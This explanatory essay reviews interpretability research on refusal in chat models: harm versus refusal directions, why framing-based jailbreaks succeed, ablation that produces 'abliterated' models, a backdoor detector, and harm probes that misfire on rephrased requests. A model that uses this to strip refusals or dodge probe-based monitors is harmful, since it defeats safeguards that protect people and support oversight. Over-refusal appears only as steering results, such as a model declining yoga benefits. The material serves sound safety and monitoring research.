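# Do language models represent a request's content separately from its framing?

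## Content, framing and the tools for finding them inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. Companies that offer one as a chat assistant train it further to follow instructions and decline requests that could cause harm. Any request to such an assistant has content and framing. The content, or goal, is the task the user asks the model to carry out, however it is worded. The framing is how the user presents that task, such as through a persona, a story, a hypothetical, an argument, a choice of tense or a cipher. The distinction comes from the study of human choice. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) borrow its standard example in *Hiding in Plain Text*, where the same medical odds are described as either 90% survival or 10% mortality.

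Framing can also get a language model to comply with a request it would refuse if asked plainly. A prompt that gets a model to do this is called a jailbreak, and many jailbreaks state the harmful task openly and change only the text around it. The model may mix the task with its presentation and fail to recognize the harm. Or it may represent the two separately, with the framing acting on the decision to refuse. Telling these explanations apart requires looking inside the model.

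A harmless request shows what can vary:

| Framing | Request |
|---|---|
| Plain | List three ways to keep bread fresh. |
| Roleplay | You are a village baker with a new apprentice, who says: "List three ways to keep bread fresh." Answer as the baker. |
| Hypothetical | Suppose a household had no freezer. Which three methods would keep its bread fresh? |
| Persuasion | My family throws away a lot of bread, and good advice would save us money. List three ways to keep bread fresh. |
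| Another language | Citez trois façons de garder le pain frais. |

In the roleplay and persuasion rows, the plain sentence appears word for word inside a wrapper of added text. The hypothetical and the French version rewrite the sentence itself, so there is no wrapper to remove and no shared wording to compare. The hypothetical also changes the task slightly, since freezing is no longer an answer. Farzam and colleagues write a prompt as $X = S(G, F)$, a function of a goal $G$ and a framing $F$. They warn against expecting the two to be completely separable, because some goals can't be combined with some framings into a coherent prompt.

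### From text to activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

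where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention term has gone in. Each layer adds to the running sum and replaces nothing. Researchers call that sum the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation.

One added term comes from the MLP, a small network inside the layer that transforms each token's vector separately. The other comes from attention, which moves information between tokens through parallel units called heads. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), each head gathers information only from the current and earlier positions and writes the result into the current position's stream.

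Text placed after a request therefore cannot change the activations of the request's own tokens, but text placed before it can. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) notes that, in its own measurements, an unchanged reading at the request is partly a result of the architecture if the wrapper puts its rules after the request.

Chat software also inserts template tokens after the user's message to mark where the reply begins. These tokens come last, so attention at those positions can draw on the request and on the wrapper text before and after it. Studies therefore tend to measure at two places: the request position (the request's tokens, or the last of them) and the response start (the template tokens just before the reply).

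### Finding a direction and testing it

The simplest way to look for a concept among thousands of numbers is to subtract one average from another. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations $x_i^{(\ell)}$ at every layer $\ell$ and every response-start token $i$. Then they computed the difference in means:

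$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(\ell)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(\ell)}(t).$$

The vector $r$ points from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Quirks of single prompts tend to average out, but any systematic difference between the two sets remains, which may include topic or phrasing as well as harm. To limit differences other than harm, Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one they wrote to match its topic, grammatical form and requested output.

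Every combination of layer and token yields its own candidate vector. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that did best in two interventions on held-out prompts, with little other change in the model's behaviour. The first was steering, which adds the vector to the activations at its layer of origin:

$$x \leftarrow x + r.$$

Models steered this way refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. The other intervention was ablation, which removes the direction everywhere:

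$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x.$$

Here $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one, and $\hat r^{\top}x$ is the component of the activation $x$ along it. The formula subtracts this component at every layer and token. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. After this ablation, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers.

The name "refusal direction" describes the vector's effect, and Arditi and colleagues concede that the vector might represent harm, danger or something with no simple name. Other directions can control refusal too. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole cones of them, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between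 refusing and over-refusing (declining harmless requests). *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which the same subtraction at the request's last token gave a different vector, one that signals harm rather than refusal.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels to see whether it can predict a property of the input. A linear probe has the form $\hat y = g(Wh + b)$. High accuracy means that the information is present, but later layers may never use it, and the probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the label. Barez and colleagues recommend retraining the probe on randomly assigned labels as a check. If it still does well, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the activations. Researchers can also ablate the probe's direction and watch the model's behaviour. A change suggests that the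 model relied on the information, but the lack of one is harder to interpret because a second copy may exist elsewhere in the network.

For detection alone, mere presence can be enough. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with a planted backdoor, a harmful behaviour that only a trigger sets off. A direction from a few generic question-and-answer prompts, none of them containing the trigger, picked out the triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC measures how well a score ranks one class above another: 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

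Patching tests causation without requiring the experimenter to choose a direction beforehand. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, records activations in one run and substitutes them at the same place in the other. Suppose a model refuses a plain request but complies with the wrapped version. If patching activations from the start of the response in the plain run into the wrapped run restores the refusal, then the wrapper's effect passes through that place. This doesn't show how the effect got there. Steering has a similar limit. Barez and colleagues caution that an added vector may disturb several features at once and produce the expected behaviour through an unintended mechanism.

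### Three senses of "separately"

With these tools, the claim that a model represents content and framing separately can mean three things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

Readout is the least demanding form of separation, requiring only that one probe can recover the content and another the framing. Success is unsurprising because a vector with thousands of entries can hold a lot of information.

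A stricter test is whether the contrast is stable, meaning that the difference between harmful and harmless looks the same whichever framing surrounds it. Researchers test this by training a probe under one condition and applying it under another, or by computing a parallelism score, which *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) defines as a measure of whether the offset between two concepts keeps its direction across contexts. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports both measures alongside ordinary decoding accuracy. In sessions where the model drew the right inference, its representation of the context was easier to decode and more consistent across stimuli. In failed sessions, the shift between contexts varied with the stimulus, which the paper calls entangled. Neither paper studies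 harmful requests, but the same measures can be applied to them unchanged.

Two factors can be edited independently if an edit to one changes the behaviour that depends on it and leaves the rest unchanged. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark built on facts about entities, tests both conditions. Its "Cause" score measures whether an edit changes the intended attribute, and its "Iso" score measures whether the other attributes stay the same. For example, an edit to the continent of Paris should not change its language. Swapping in the entire activation of another city changes all the attributes together. This method fails completely in *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes the test, while more selective methods show some separation. According to *RAVEL*, fully separating two attributes may be impossible in a given model.

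The refusal direction does fairly well by this standard. When Arditi and colleagues made the ablation permanent, most models scored close to their original results on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. The researchers note that its questions touch on conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

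### A two-by-two example

Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers, and four prompts, harmful or harmless and plain or wrapped:

| | Plain | Wrapped, factors add | Wrapped, contrast shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Harmful | (4, 0) | (4, 3) | (1, 3) |

In the middle column, the effects of harm and the wrapper add together. Harm adds 4 to the first number and the wrapper adds 3 to the second, whether or not the other is present. The content contrast, harmful minus harmless, is therefore (4, 0) with or without the wrapper.

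In the last column the wrapped contrast is (1, 3) − (0, 3) = (1, 0), a quarter of the plain contrast, (4, 0). Chowdhury and colleagues measure this change with a projection score, $\langle\delta, r\rangle / \lVert r\rVert^2$, where $r$ is the plain contrast and $\delta$ the wrapped one (they add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero). Here the score is 4/16 = 0.25. A parallelism score would not show this loss, because (1, 0) and (4, 0) point the same way. If the wrapped harmful prompt had instead landed on (0, 7), the wrapped contrast would be (0, 4), which is the same length as the plain contrast but at right angles to it, and the projection score would be zero.

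A probe can still read content in the shrunken case, since a threshold of 0.5 on the first number sorts all four prompts correctly. But a probe trained only on plain prompts would more naturally have a threshold of 2, halfway between the groups, and would classify the wrapped harmful prompt as harmless.

Suppose the model itself refuses whenever the first number exceeds 2. It complies with the wrapped harmful prompt at (1, 3), and still complies if we erase the wrapper's coordinate, which leaves (1, 0). Steering by (3, 0) moves the harmful prompt to (4, 3) and the harmless wrapped prompt to (3, 3), so the model refuses both. Adding only 1.5 to the first number would make it refuse just the harmful one. But the gap between the two prompts has shrunk from 4 to 1, so the scatter in real activations could make them hard to separate.

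Statisticians call a departure from addition an interaction. Here it is (1, 3) − (4, 0) − (0, 3) + (0, 0) = (−3, 0). Some interaction is probably normal in language models. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) splits the activations of words in context into an effect of the word, an effect of its grammatical class and an interaction, and finds all three in six models. An interaction appeared even in a model trained on an artificial language whose structure was purely additive. Judging whether a jailbreak is at work therefore requires knowing how much the wrapper alters the content contrast, where in the prompt the change occurs and whether refusal depends on it, since some change alone is no evidence of a jailbreak.

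### Two hypotheses about why jailbreaks work

The best-known explanations of jailbreaks predate most of these measurements. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways safety training fails.

Competing objectives is a conflict between things developers train the same model to do: predict text, follow instructions and be safe. A prompt can be written so that refusing would go against the first two. One kind of attack dictates how the reply opens, so that a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation. When Wei and colleagues replaced the dictated opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

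Mismatched generalisation occurs when safety training does not cover an ability the model gained in pretraining. Pretraining data is far larger and more varied than safety training data, so a model can follow instructions in forms, such as a text encoding, in which it was not trained to refuse. It then responds "without safety considerations", as Wei and colleagues put it.

Attacks based on the two hypotheses succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts tested, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety tests. Wei and colleagues tested models from the spring of 2023 and could see only the models' inputs and outputs. They stated both hypotheses in terms of data and training, so any claim about activations is an inference from them.

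If objectives compete, the model should still represent the harm. The contrast between harmful and harmless requests should stay near full size at the request position and weaken at the response start, where the competing instructions can affect the reply. In the toy example, the request would be at (4, 3) and the response start at (1, 3).

Mismatched generalisation could arise in two ways inside a model. The harm contrast may never form, so that an encoded harmful request and an encoded harmless one lie close together on the harm axis even though the model can decode the task well enough to perform it. Or the contrast may form, but safety training never connected it to refusal for inputs of that kind. In the second case, probe results would match those for competing objectives, with harm present and refusal absent. An intervention could distinguish the two, because patching out the contribution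 of a wrapper's instructions should restore refusal if those instructions were suppressing it, but not if the connection was never learned. A single attack may also exploit both competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and Chua and colleagues found successful jailbreaks that lowered the refusal signal, the harm signal or both before the reply began.

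## How the judgement of harm is stored apart from the decision to refuse

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. An average over harmful requests is therefore largely an average over refused ones, so the subtraction that Arditi and colleagues used cannot show whether the resulting direction represents harm or refusal. Researchers can distinguish the two by studying cases where a model mistakenly answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied such mistakes in the chat models Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

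### Four groups of requests

Zhao and colleagues first observed that the models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the user's message were deleted. This suggested that, at least in some cases, refusal forms at those tokens, after the model has read the whole request. They therefore compared activations at the request's last token with activations at the start of the response.

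They sorted plain requests, without any jailbreak wrapper, into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The two groups in which the model behaved as intended served as reference clusters. For each request in the other two groups, they measured which cluster its activation $h$ was closer to, with a score of the form

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}),$$

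where each $\mu$ represents a cluster. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so a positive score places the request with the refused harmful ones.

| Request | Model's behaviour | Nearer cluster at the last request token | Nearer cluster at the response start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless | Refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

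The models mistakenly answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. At the last request token, both groups clustered with requests that were equally harmful, but at the start of the response they clustered with requests that the models had likewise answered or refused. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens and found that both groups clustered by harm in all three models only at the last request token.

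Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the pattern at the response start. Activations there may still track harm, but the model may by then have misjudged these particular requests, which would explain why it answers or refuses wrongly. Clustering can't rule this out, so they turned to steering.

### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction as a difference in mean activations at the last token of the request. Adding it to the activations of harmless requests made the models refuse them. Adding the refusal direction has the same effect, so ordinary steering does not distinguish the two directions.

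The reply inversion test asks a question to which a harmful request should get a "yes". After the request, the prompt continues, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues' conference slides give the typical outcomes:

| Request in the question | No steering | Steering with the harm direction | Adding the refusal direction |
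|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harm direction makes a model decline an ordinary request but say "Certainly" to the inverted question. A vector that only promoted the words of refusal could not produce both responses.

The effect of the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" for harmless requests as a sign that the model's judgement has not moved. But "No" is also a typical refusal word, and in the second row the refusal direction produces it even where the correct answer is "Certainly". The direction evidently promotes such words regardless of the model's judgement, so the unchanged answer is weak evidence about that judgement. In a comment on the study's LessWrong post, a reader made the related objection that answering "No" is not the same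 as declining to answer. According to the reply, "refusal direction" is indeed a functional name and the effect may be shallow. If the prompt did not dictate the two possible answers, the reply continued, the model would probably sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

Attempts to repeat the test have had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that steering with the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result did not hold in a stricter version that used steering vectors of equal length and a random direction for comparison. There, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them towards "safe". Outside the original three models, this test therefore provides causal evidence only for Qwen2.5-14B, and only in a minority of its replies.

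### How far apart the two directions are

Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions in Llama 2. Reblitz-Richardson measured 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also reports weak similarity in conversations where an attack unfolds over several turns, and harm remained easier to separate than refusal. However, unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are usually nearly perpendicular. Reblitz-Richardson gives a chance cosine of 0.012 for two unrelated directions in OLMo-3-7B, so the measured overlaps are small but well above that figure.

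The result also depends on where researchers compute the refusal direction. In GPT-OSS, a refusal direction taken from the request's last token had a cosine similarity of 0.977 with the harm direction. Reblitz-Richardson calls this nearly tautological because the two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, examined this dependence in 12 small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters) from four families. Each direction came from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Every prompt in the main harmful set ended in a full stop and most harmless ones did not, so a classifier using only punctuation would have scored an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed the closing punctuation first.

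One method of reading the activations took the largest value of each number in the vector across all tokens of the prompt. The best direction then had a mean AUROC of 0.982 across the 12 models. The other method read only the last token. In the four chat models, it gave an AUROC of 0.972 on the bare prompt and 0.993 with the chat template, where the last token belongs to the start of the response. The highest score therefore comes from the position that Zhao and colleagues found to follow the model's behaviour. This is consistent with their finding because most harmful prompts are also refused, so a probe that detects refusal will also score well at detecting harm.

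The largest-value direction and the response-start direction were 73° to 75° apart on average, depending on the layer, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.26 to 0.30. Llorente-Saguer then projected the response-start direction out of the activations and fitted a new direction to what was left:

- At the response start, AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40. In Llama-3.2-1B it went from 0.999 to 0.601.
- Under the largest-value reading, AUROC changed by at most 0.02, and the difference between harmful and harmless averages kept at least 89% of its length.

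So a detector can lose almost all of the direction found at the response start and still recognise harmful prompts from the request. It is less certain that this direction should be called a "refusal direction" in these models, because Llorente-Saguer computed it as Arditi and colleagues did but chose the layer by how well it separated the prompts, without testing its effect on refusal. Taking the largest value of each number across tokens also produces a vector that no single token has, which could explain some of the angle. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two readings capture separate features or two views of the same one.

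### Recognition in models that no longer refuse

Removing refusal from the model itself gives more direct evidence. Hobbyists publish "abliterated" versions of many open models, whose weights have been permanently edited to remove the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer included one from each model family, and the AUROC for detecting harmful prompts was within 0.003 of the value for the ordinary chat versions. Further training can also remove refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that training models to accept harmful instructions left their harm signal largely unchanged.

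A second detector gave a similar comparison without using harmful examples to fit its reference. For *LatentBiopsy*, Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, took 200 harmless prompts and found the direction $c$ along which their last-token activations varied most. The detector measures a new prompt's angle to that direction,

$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{h \cdot c}{\lVert h \rVert}\right),$$

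and flags the prompt if $\theta$ is unusual for harmless text. AUROC was 0.950 for the chat version of Qwen3.5-0.8B and 0.952 for the abliterated one. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the figures were 0.942 and 0.937.

This detector measures how unusual a prompt is, which may differ from how harmful it is. Harmful prompts had larger angles than harmless ones in one family and smaller angles in the other. In the 12-model study, where punctuation was removed and the largest activation values were used, a similar score based only on harmless prompts stayed below 0.78 on every model. The original figures may therefore depend partly on the choice of prompts or how they were processed. The comparison between chat and abliterated versions is more reliable because both were given the same prompts.

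Models also seem to learn to recognise harm before they learn to refuse. In both of Llorente-Saguer's studies, base models, which have had no chat training, scored about as well as chat models at recognising harm. In three of the four families, a direction fitted on the base model worked almost unchanged on the chat model. In the fourth, Gemma 3, chat training rotated the harm direction by 73°, and the base model's direction caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. A new direction fitted on the chat model still worked well. By contrast, Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in OLMo-3 had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, so most of it appears to come from post-training.

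### From recognising harm to refusing

If a model can still recognise harm when it doesn't refuse, some later computation must normally connect the two. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) looked for this computation in FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B that skips some layers for some tokens to save computation. Skipping layers raised the rate of harmful responses on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, from 8.3% to 41.7%. Restoring the skipped layers while the model read the prompt reduced the rate to 9.6%, but restoring them only while it wrote the answer left the rate at 36.4%. This suggests that much of the loss of safety occurred before the model began its reply.

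Li and Harris trained a probe at each layer on the last input token. By layer 16 of 32, the AUROC for detecting harmfulness was 0.946. Yet for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the layer-20 probe detected harm and the model still gave a harmful answer.

They next switched a single later layer on or off while the model read the prompt. In six cases, skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer, and in one case running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change. Later layers can therefore determine whether the model refuses after harm is already readable, but refusal rarely depended on any one of them.

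In another experiment, Li and Harris replaced a harmless prompt's activation at its last token in layer 16 with the one from a harmful prompt. The harmless prompt was a request for a tutorial to help developers find and repair authentication vulnerabilities, and the harmful one was a request for a tutorial to help attackers exploit them. After the swap, the model's answer began with a disclaimer that it was "not capable of providing tutorials", then outlined how developers could repair the vulnerabilities. A random vector of the same length did not produce the disclaimer, and putting the harmless prompt's own activation back reproduced the original answer exactly.

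The patch changed the model's willingness without changing the task. This is close to the independent editing described earlier, though the evidence is only one pair of prompts and a partial refusal. The architecture helps explain the result, because the patch left every earlier token unchanged, so later layers could still retrieve the developers' task from the words of the request.

Model families may differ in how much of their moral judgement they use when refusing a request. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests to OLMo-3 and patched activations from one request into the other, but only along directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. As the number of directions grew from 1 to 16, the patch reproduced up to 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgement. For refusal, the figure levelled off at 22% to 24%, no higher than with a single harm direction. The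 sample was too small to establish this gap, since the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Llama-3.1-8B showed no such gap, with the patch reproducing 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement.

Another result from Llama-3.1 weakens the general claim of separation. Ablating the model's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions left it at about 75%. In OLMo-3, ablating the refusal direction lowered accuracy by only two points. So in some models the decision to refuse is tied to moral judgement, even if harm remains readable after refusal is removed.

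### Several kinds of refusal with a shared part

Models also decline requests that involve no harm, for instance because they lack the information. If the refusal direction represented harm, these refusals should look quite different inside the model from refusals of harmful requests.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested this with 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic. One prompt might ask for the phone number of an invented person, which the model cannot know, and another for the number of a real person whose privacy is at stake. Each had a matched version that the model should answer. Subtracting the answerable prompts from the refused ones gave a direction for each kind of refusal. Across six models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike.

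The shared part favoured words such as "sorry" and suppressed words such as "sure". In the last few layers the directions diverged, and the safety direction favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify" because the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. A probe trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where 50% is chance.

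The 11 refusal directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* are less alike, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 and a few pairs close to perpendicular. The study analyzed activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. A small core of features appeared in all kinds of refusal, and others were specific to one style or subject, such as legal disclaimers.

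Ablation gave similar results. In Gemma 2, removing any one of the 11 directions turned at most 14% of refusals of harmful prompts into answers, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81%. Refusal is thus a family of related responses, and the part they share also operates when there is no harm to recognise. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions also vary between risk categories, and do so more than refusal directions.

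### A verdict about a task is not the task

The evidence for a harm signal distinct from refusal is fairly strong, at least for plain requests. This does not show that models store a request's content apart from its framing, because a harm signal is a judgement about the content, not a record of it. In the earlier two-number example, a request to forge a cheque and a request to break into a car could both have 4 as their first number, so that number would not distinguish them. Category-specific harm directions add some detail, but each category still covers many tasks.

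The judgement of harm may also depend on the framing. The two tutorials in Li and Harris's experiment concern the same vulnerabilities and differ mainly in who will use the knowledge and why. A user can state such a purpose in the request itself or in a wrapper around it. If a wrapper lowers the harm signal, the model may no longer represent the task, or it may still represent the task but rate it as less harmful because of the stated purpose. If the model then carries out the harmful task, it has clearly kept enough information to do so, regardless of its harm signal.

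An unchanged harm signal is also ambiguous. The wrapper could change most of the rest of the representation but not this component, or the probe could be responding to alarming words that the wrapper leaves in place. To test whether the task itself is represented separately from its framing, researchers would need a probe that can tell tasks apart, even equally harmful ones, in a framing it was not trained on. Zhao and colleagues' four groups contained only plain requests, and Llorente-Saguer's prompts were clean, single-turn and in English, so neither study could test this.

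## Whether probes read meaning or wording

Researchers usually train a harm probe on two existing collections of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. Different people wrote the collections for different purposes, so the prompts tend to differ in vocabulary and grammar as well as harm. A probe that separates them may have learned to recognise harm, or only how those harmful prompts are phrased. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that such probes mostly learn the phrasing.

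### High scores that do not carry over

Wang and colleagues tested chat models of 4 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Their probe was a support vector machine, which places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from both. Its input was the last layer's activation at the prompt's last token. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless collection of prompts, then tested it on unused prompts from those collections and then on prompts from other collections. For the second test, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

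| Test prompts | Correct label | Accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|
| Same collections as in training | Both | 98.8% to 100% |
| Dolly (new) | Harmless | 79.2% to 95.2% |
| HarmBench (new) | Harmful | 0.0% to 30.5% |
| AdvBench (new) | Harmful | 0.4% to 43.4% |

The probes caught fewer than half of the new harmful requests, which is worse than chance, so they were systematically classifying them as harmless. Grammar is a likely reason, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench and Alpaca consist largely of commands.

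Naive Bayes, a much simpler classifier that only counts how often words and short word sequences occur in each class, did nearly as well on the familiar data. It scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Separating these collections therefore doesn't require a language model's activations, though the probes may not have used the same words. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, also reached 94% to 98% on familiar data.

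### Cleaned requests and paraphrases

To separate form from harm, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Gemma-3-4B, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, was 99.0% accurate before this change and 24.4% accurate on the rewritten requests, so it flagged about three quarters of these harmless requests as harmful. Across all the models and datasets in this experiment, accuracy on rewritten requests was between 8% and 37%.

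One caption makes the paper easy to misread here because it describes the probes as accurate on the cleaned requests. If the correct label were "harmful", 24.4% would mean that the probe classified most cleaned requests as harmless, which would count against the paper's thesis. The next experiment makes sense only if the correct label is "harmless".

In that experiment, GPT-4o reworded the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench requests without changing their meaning, and the probes' accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. The requests were harmless before and after, so the original phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. But Wang and colleagues did not paraphrase any harmful requests. Since their probes also labelled most harmful requests from unfamiliar collections as harmless, they might have done the same with reworded harmful ones. The rise in accuracy is therefore evidence that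 the probes respond to phrasing, but it is little evidence that they judge reworded requests well.

The cleaning may also have turned some requests into nonsense rather than ordinary harmless text, since the instructions given to GPT-4o listed "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money".

Individual words also affected what the probes flagged. XSTest is a benchmark that includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of its harmless requests.

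### How a probe can succeed on form alone

Wang and colleagues trained their probes on harmful questions and ordinary instructions, so the requests' form and harmfulness varied together. In an invented example, suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is 3 for a question and 0 for a command, and the second is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The training set contains only harmful questions, at (3, 1), and harmless commands, at (0, 0).

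A probe that reads only the first number, with a threshold of 1.5, classifies every training prompt correctly. So does a probe that reads only the second, with a threshold of 0.5. The training data gives no reason to prefer either. A support vector machine uses both, because the boundary farthest from the two groups runs midway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them:

$$3 \times \text{form} + \text{harm} = 5.$$

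It flags any request that scores above 5.

| Request | Activation | In training | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I forge a cheque? | (3, 1) | Yes | 10 | Harmful |
| List three ways to keep bread fresh. | (0, 0) | Yes | 0 | Harmless |
| How do I keep bread fresh? | (3, 0) | No | 9 | Harmful (wrong) |
| List three ways to forge a cheque. | (0, 1) | No | 1 | Harmless (wrong) |

The probe classifies its training data perfectly but gets both new requests wrong. Wang and colleagues' probes made similar errors, flagging harmless requests in a familiar form and missing harmful ones in a new form. The activations still contain enough information to classify all four requests correctly. A probe trained on all four would have done so, because the difference between the harmful and harmless averages is then (0, 1), which has no form component.

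On the two new requests alone, the harmless one scores higher than the harmful one, so the AUROC is 0. *The Illusion of Intent* reports a similar reversal in real models, where AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 once the most predictive words were removed. An AUROC near 0, rather than near the 0.5 expected by chance, suggests that the remaining cues predicted the wrong label.

These failures therefore show what a probe picks up from such training data, but not that the model lacks a representation of harm. Wang and colleagues also blame the probes rather than the models. When they asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was malicious, 96.5% to 100% of the answers were correct on each of four collections. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because they asked about the original prompts, where alarming words could have helped the models too. Asking about the cleaned requests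 would have been more informative.

They also plotted the activations along the directions of greatest variation and found the cleaned requests close to the harmful originals. In the invented dataset, such a plot would mainly show the difference between questions and commands, because form varies more than harm. Real activations could likewise contain a small but reliable harm signal that is barely visible in the plot.

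### Controls that separate the two readings

Five controls help to establish what a probe has learned:

| Control | Procedure | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Text baseline | Train a classifier on the same prompts' words alone | Word counts would do as well |
| Matched pairs | Compare harmful and harmless requests with the same topic, form and requested output | The probe reads topic or grammar |
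| Shared wrapper | Put harmless requests in the wrapper that surrounds the harmful ones | The probe reads the wrapper |
| Held-out framing | Test on a framing absent from training | The probe has learned particular framings |
| Causal test | Steer, ablate or patch along the probe's direction and observe behaviour | The model makes no use of what the probe reads |

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) adapted the largest-value reading from Llorente-Saguer's 12-model study and fitted a harm direction on AdvBench and Alpaca in each of five models. The resulting probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on a broad test set, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 matched pairs. With the threshold unchanged, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so a good result on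 XSTest does not show that a probe can separate matched pairs.

The probes still detected harm to some extent. Within a pair, they scored the harmful request higher 83% to 93% of the time, although scores varied too much between pairs for a single threshold to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Classifiers trained on word counts alone did worse, falling from at least 0.976 to between 0.535 and 0.567, which is close to chance. The activations therefore carried some information about harm that the word counts did not.

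When Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs, AUROC rose to 0.980 or higher in the three models tested, and stayed at 0.930 or higher on two other sets of pairs. This fits the invented example, where better training data recovers the harm coordinate. But a word-count classifier trained the same way reached 0.955. The matched requests still differed in wording, and an automated judge rated the request frame as the same in only 72% of its comparisons. Testing whether probes read meaning or wording therefore requires both matched pairs and a text baseline.

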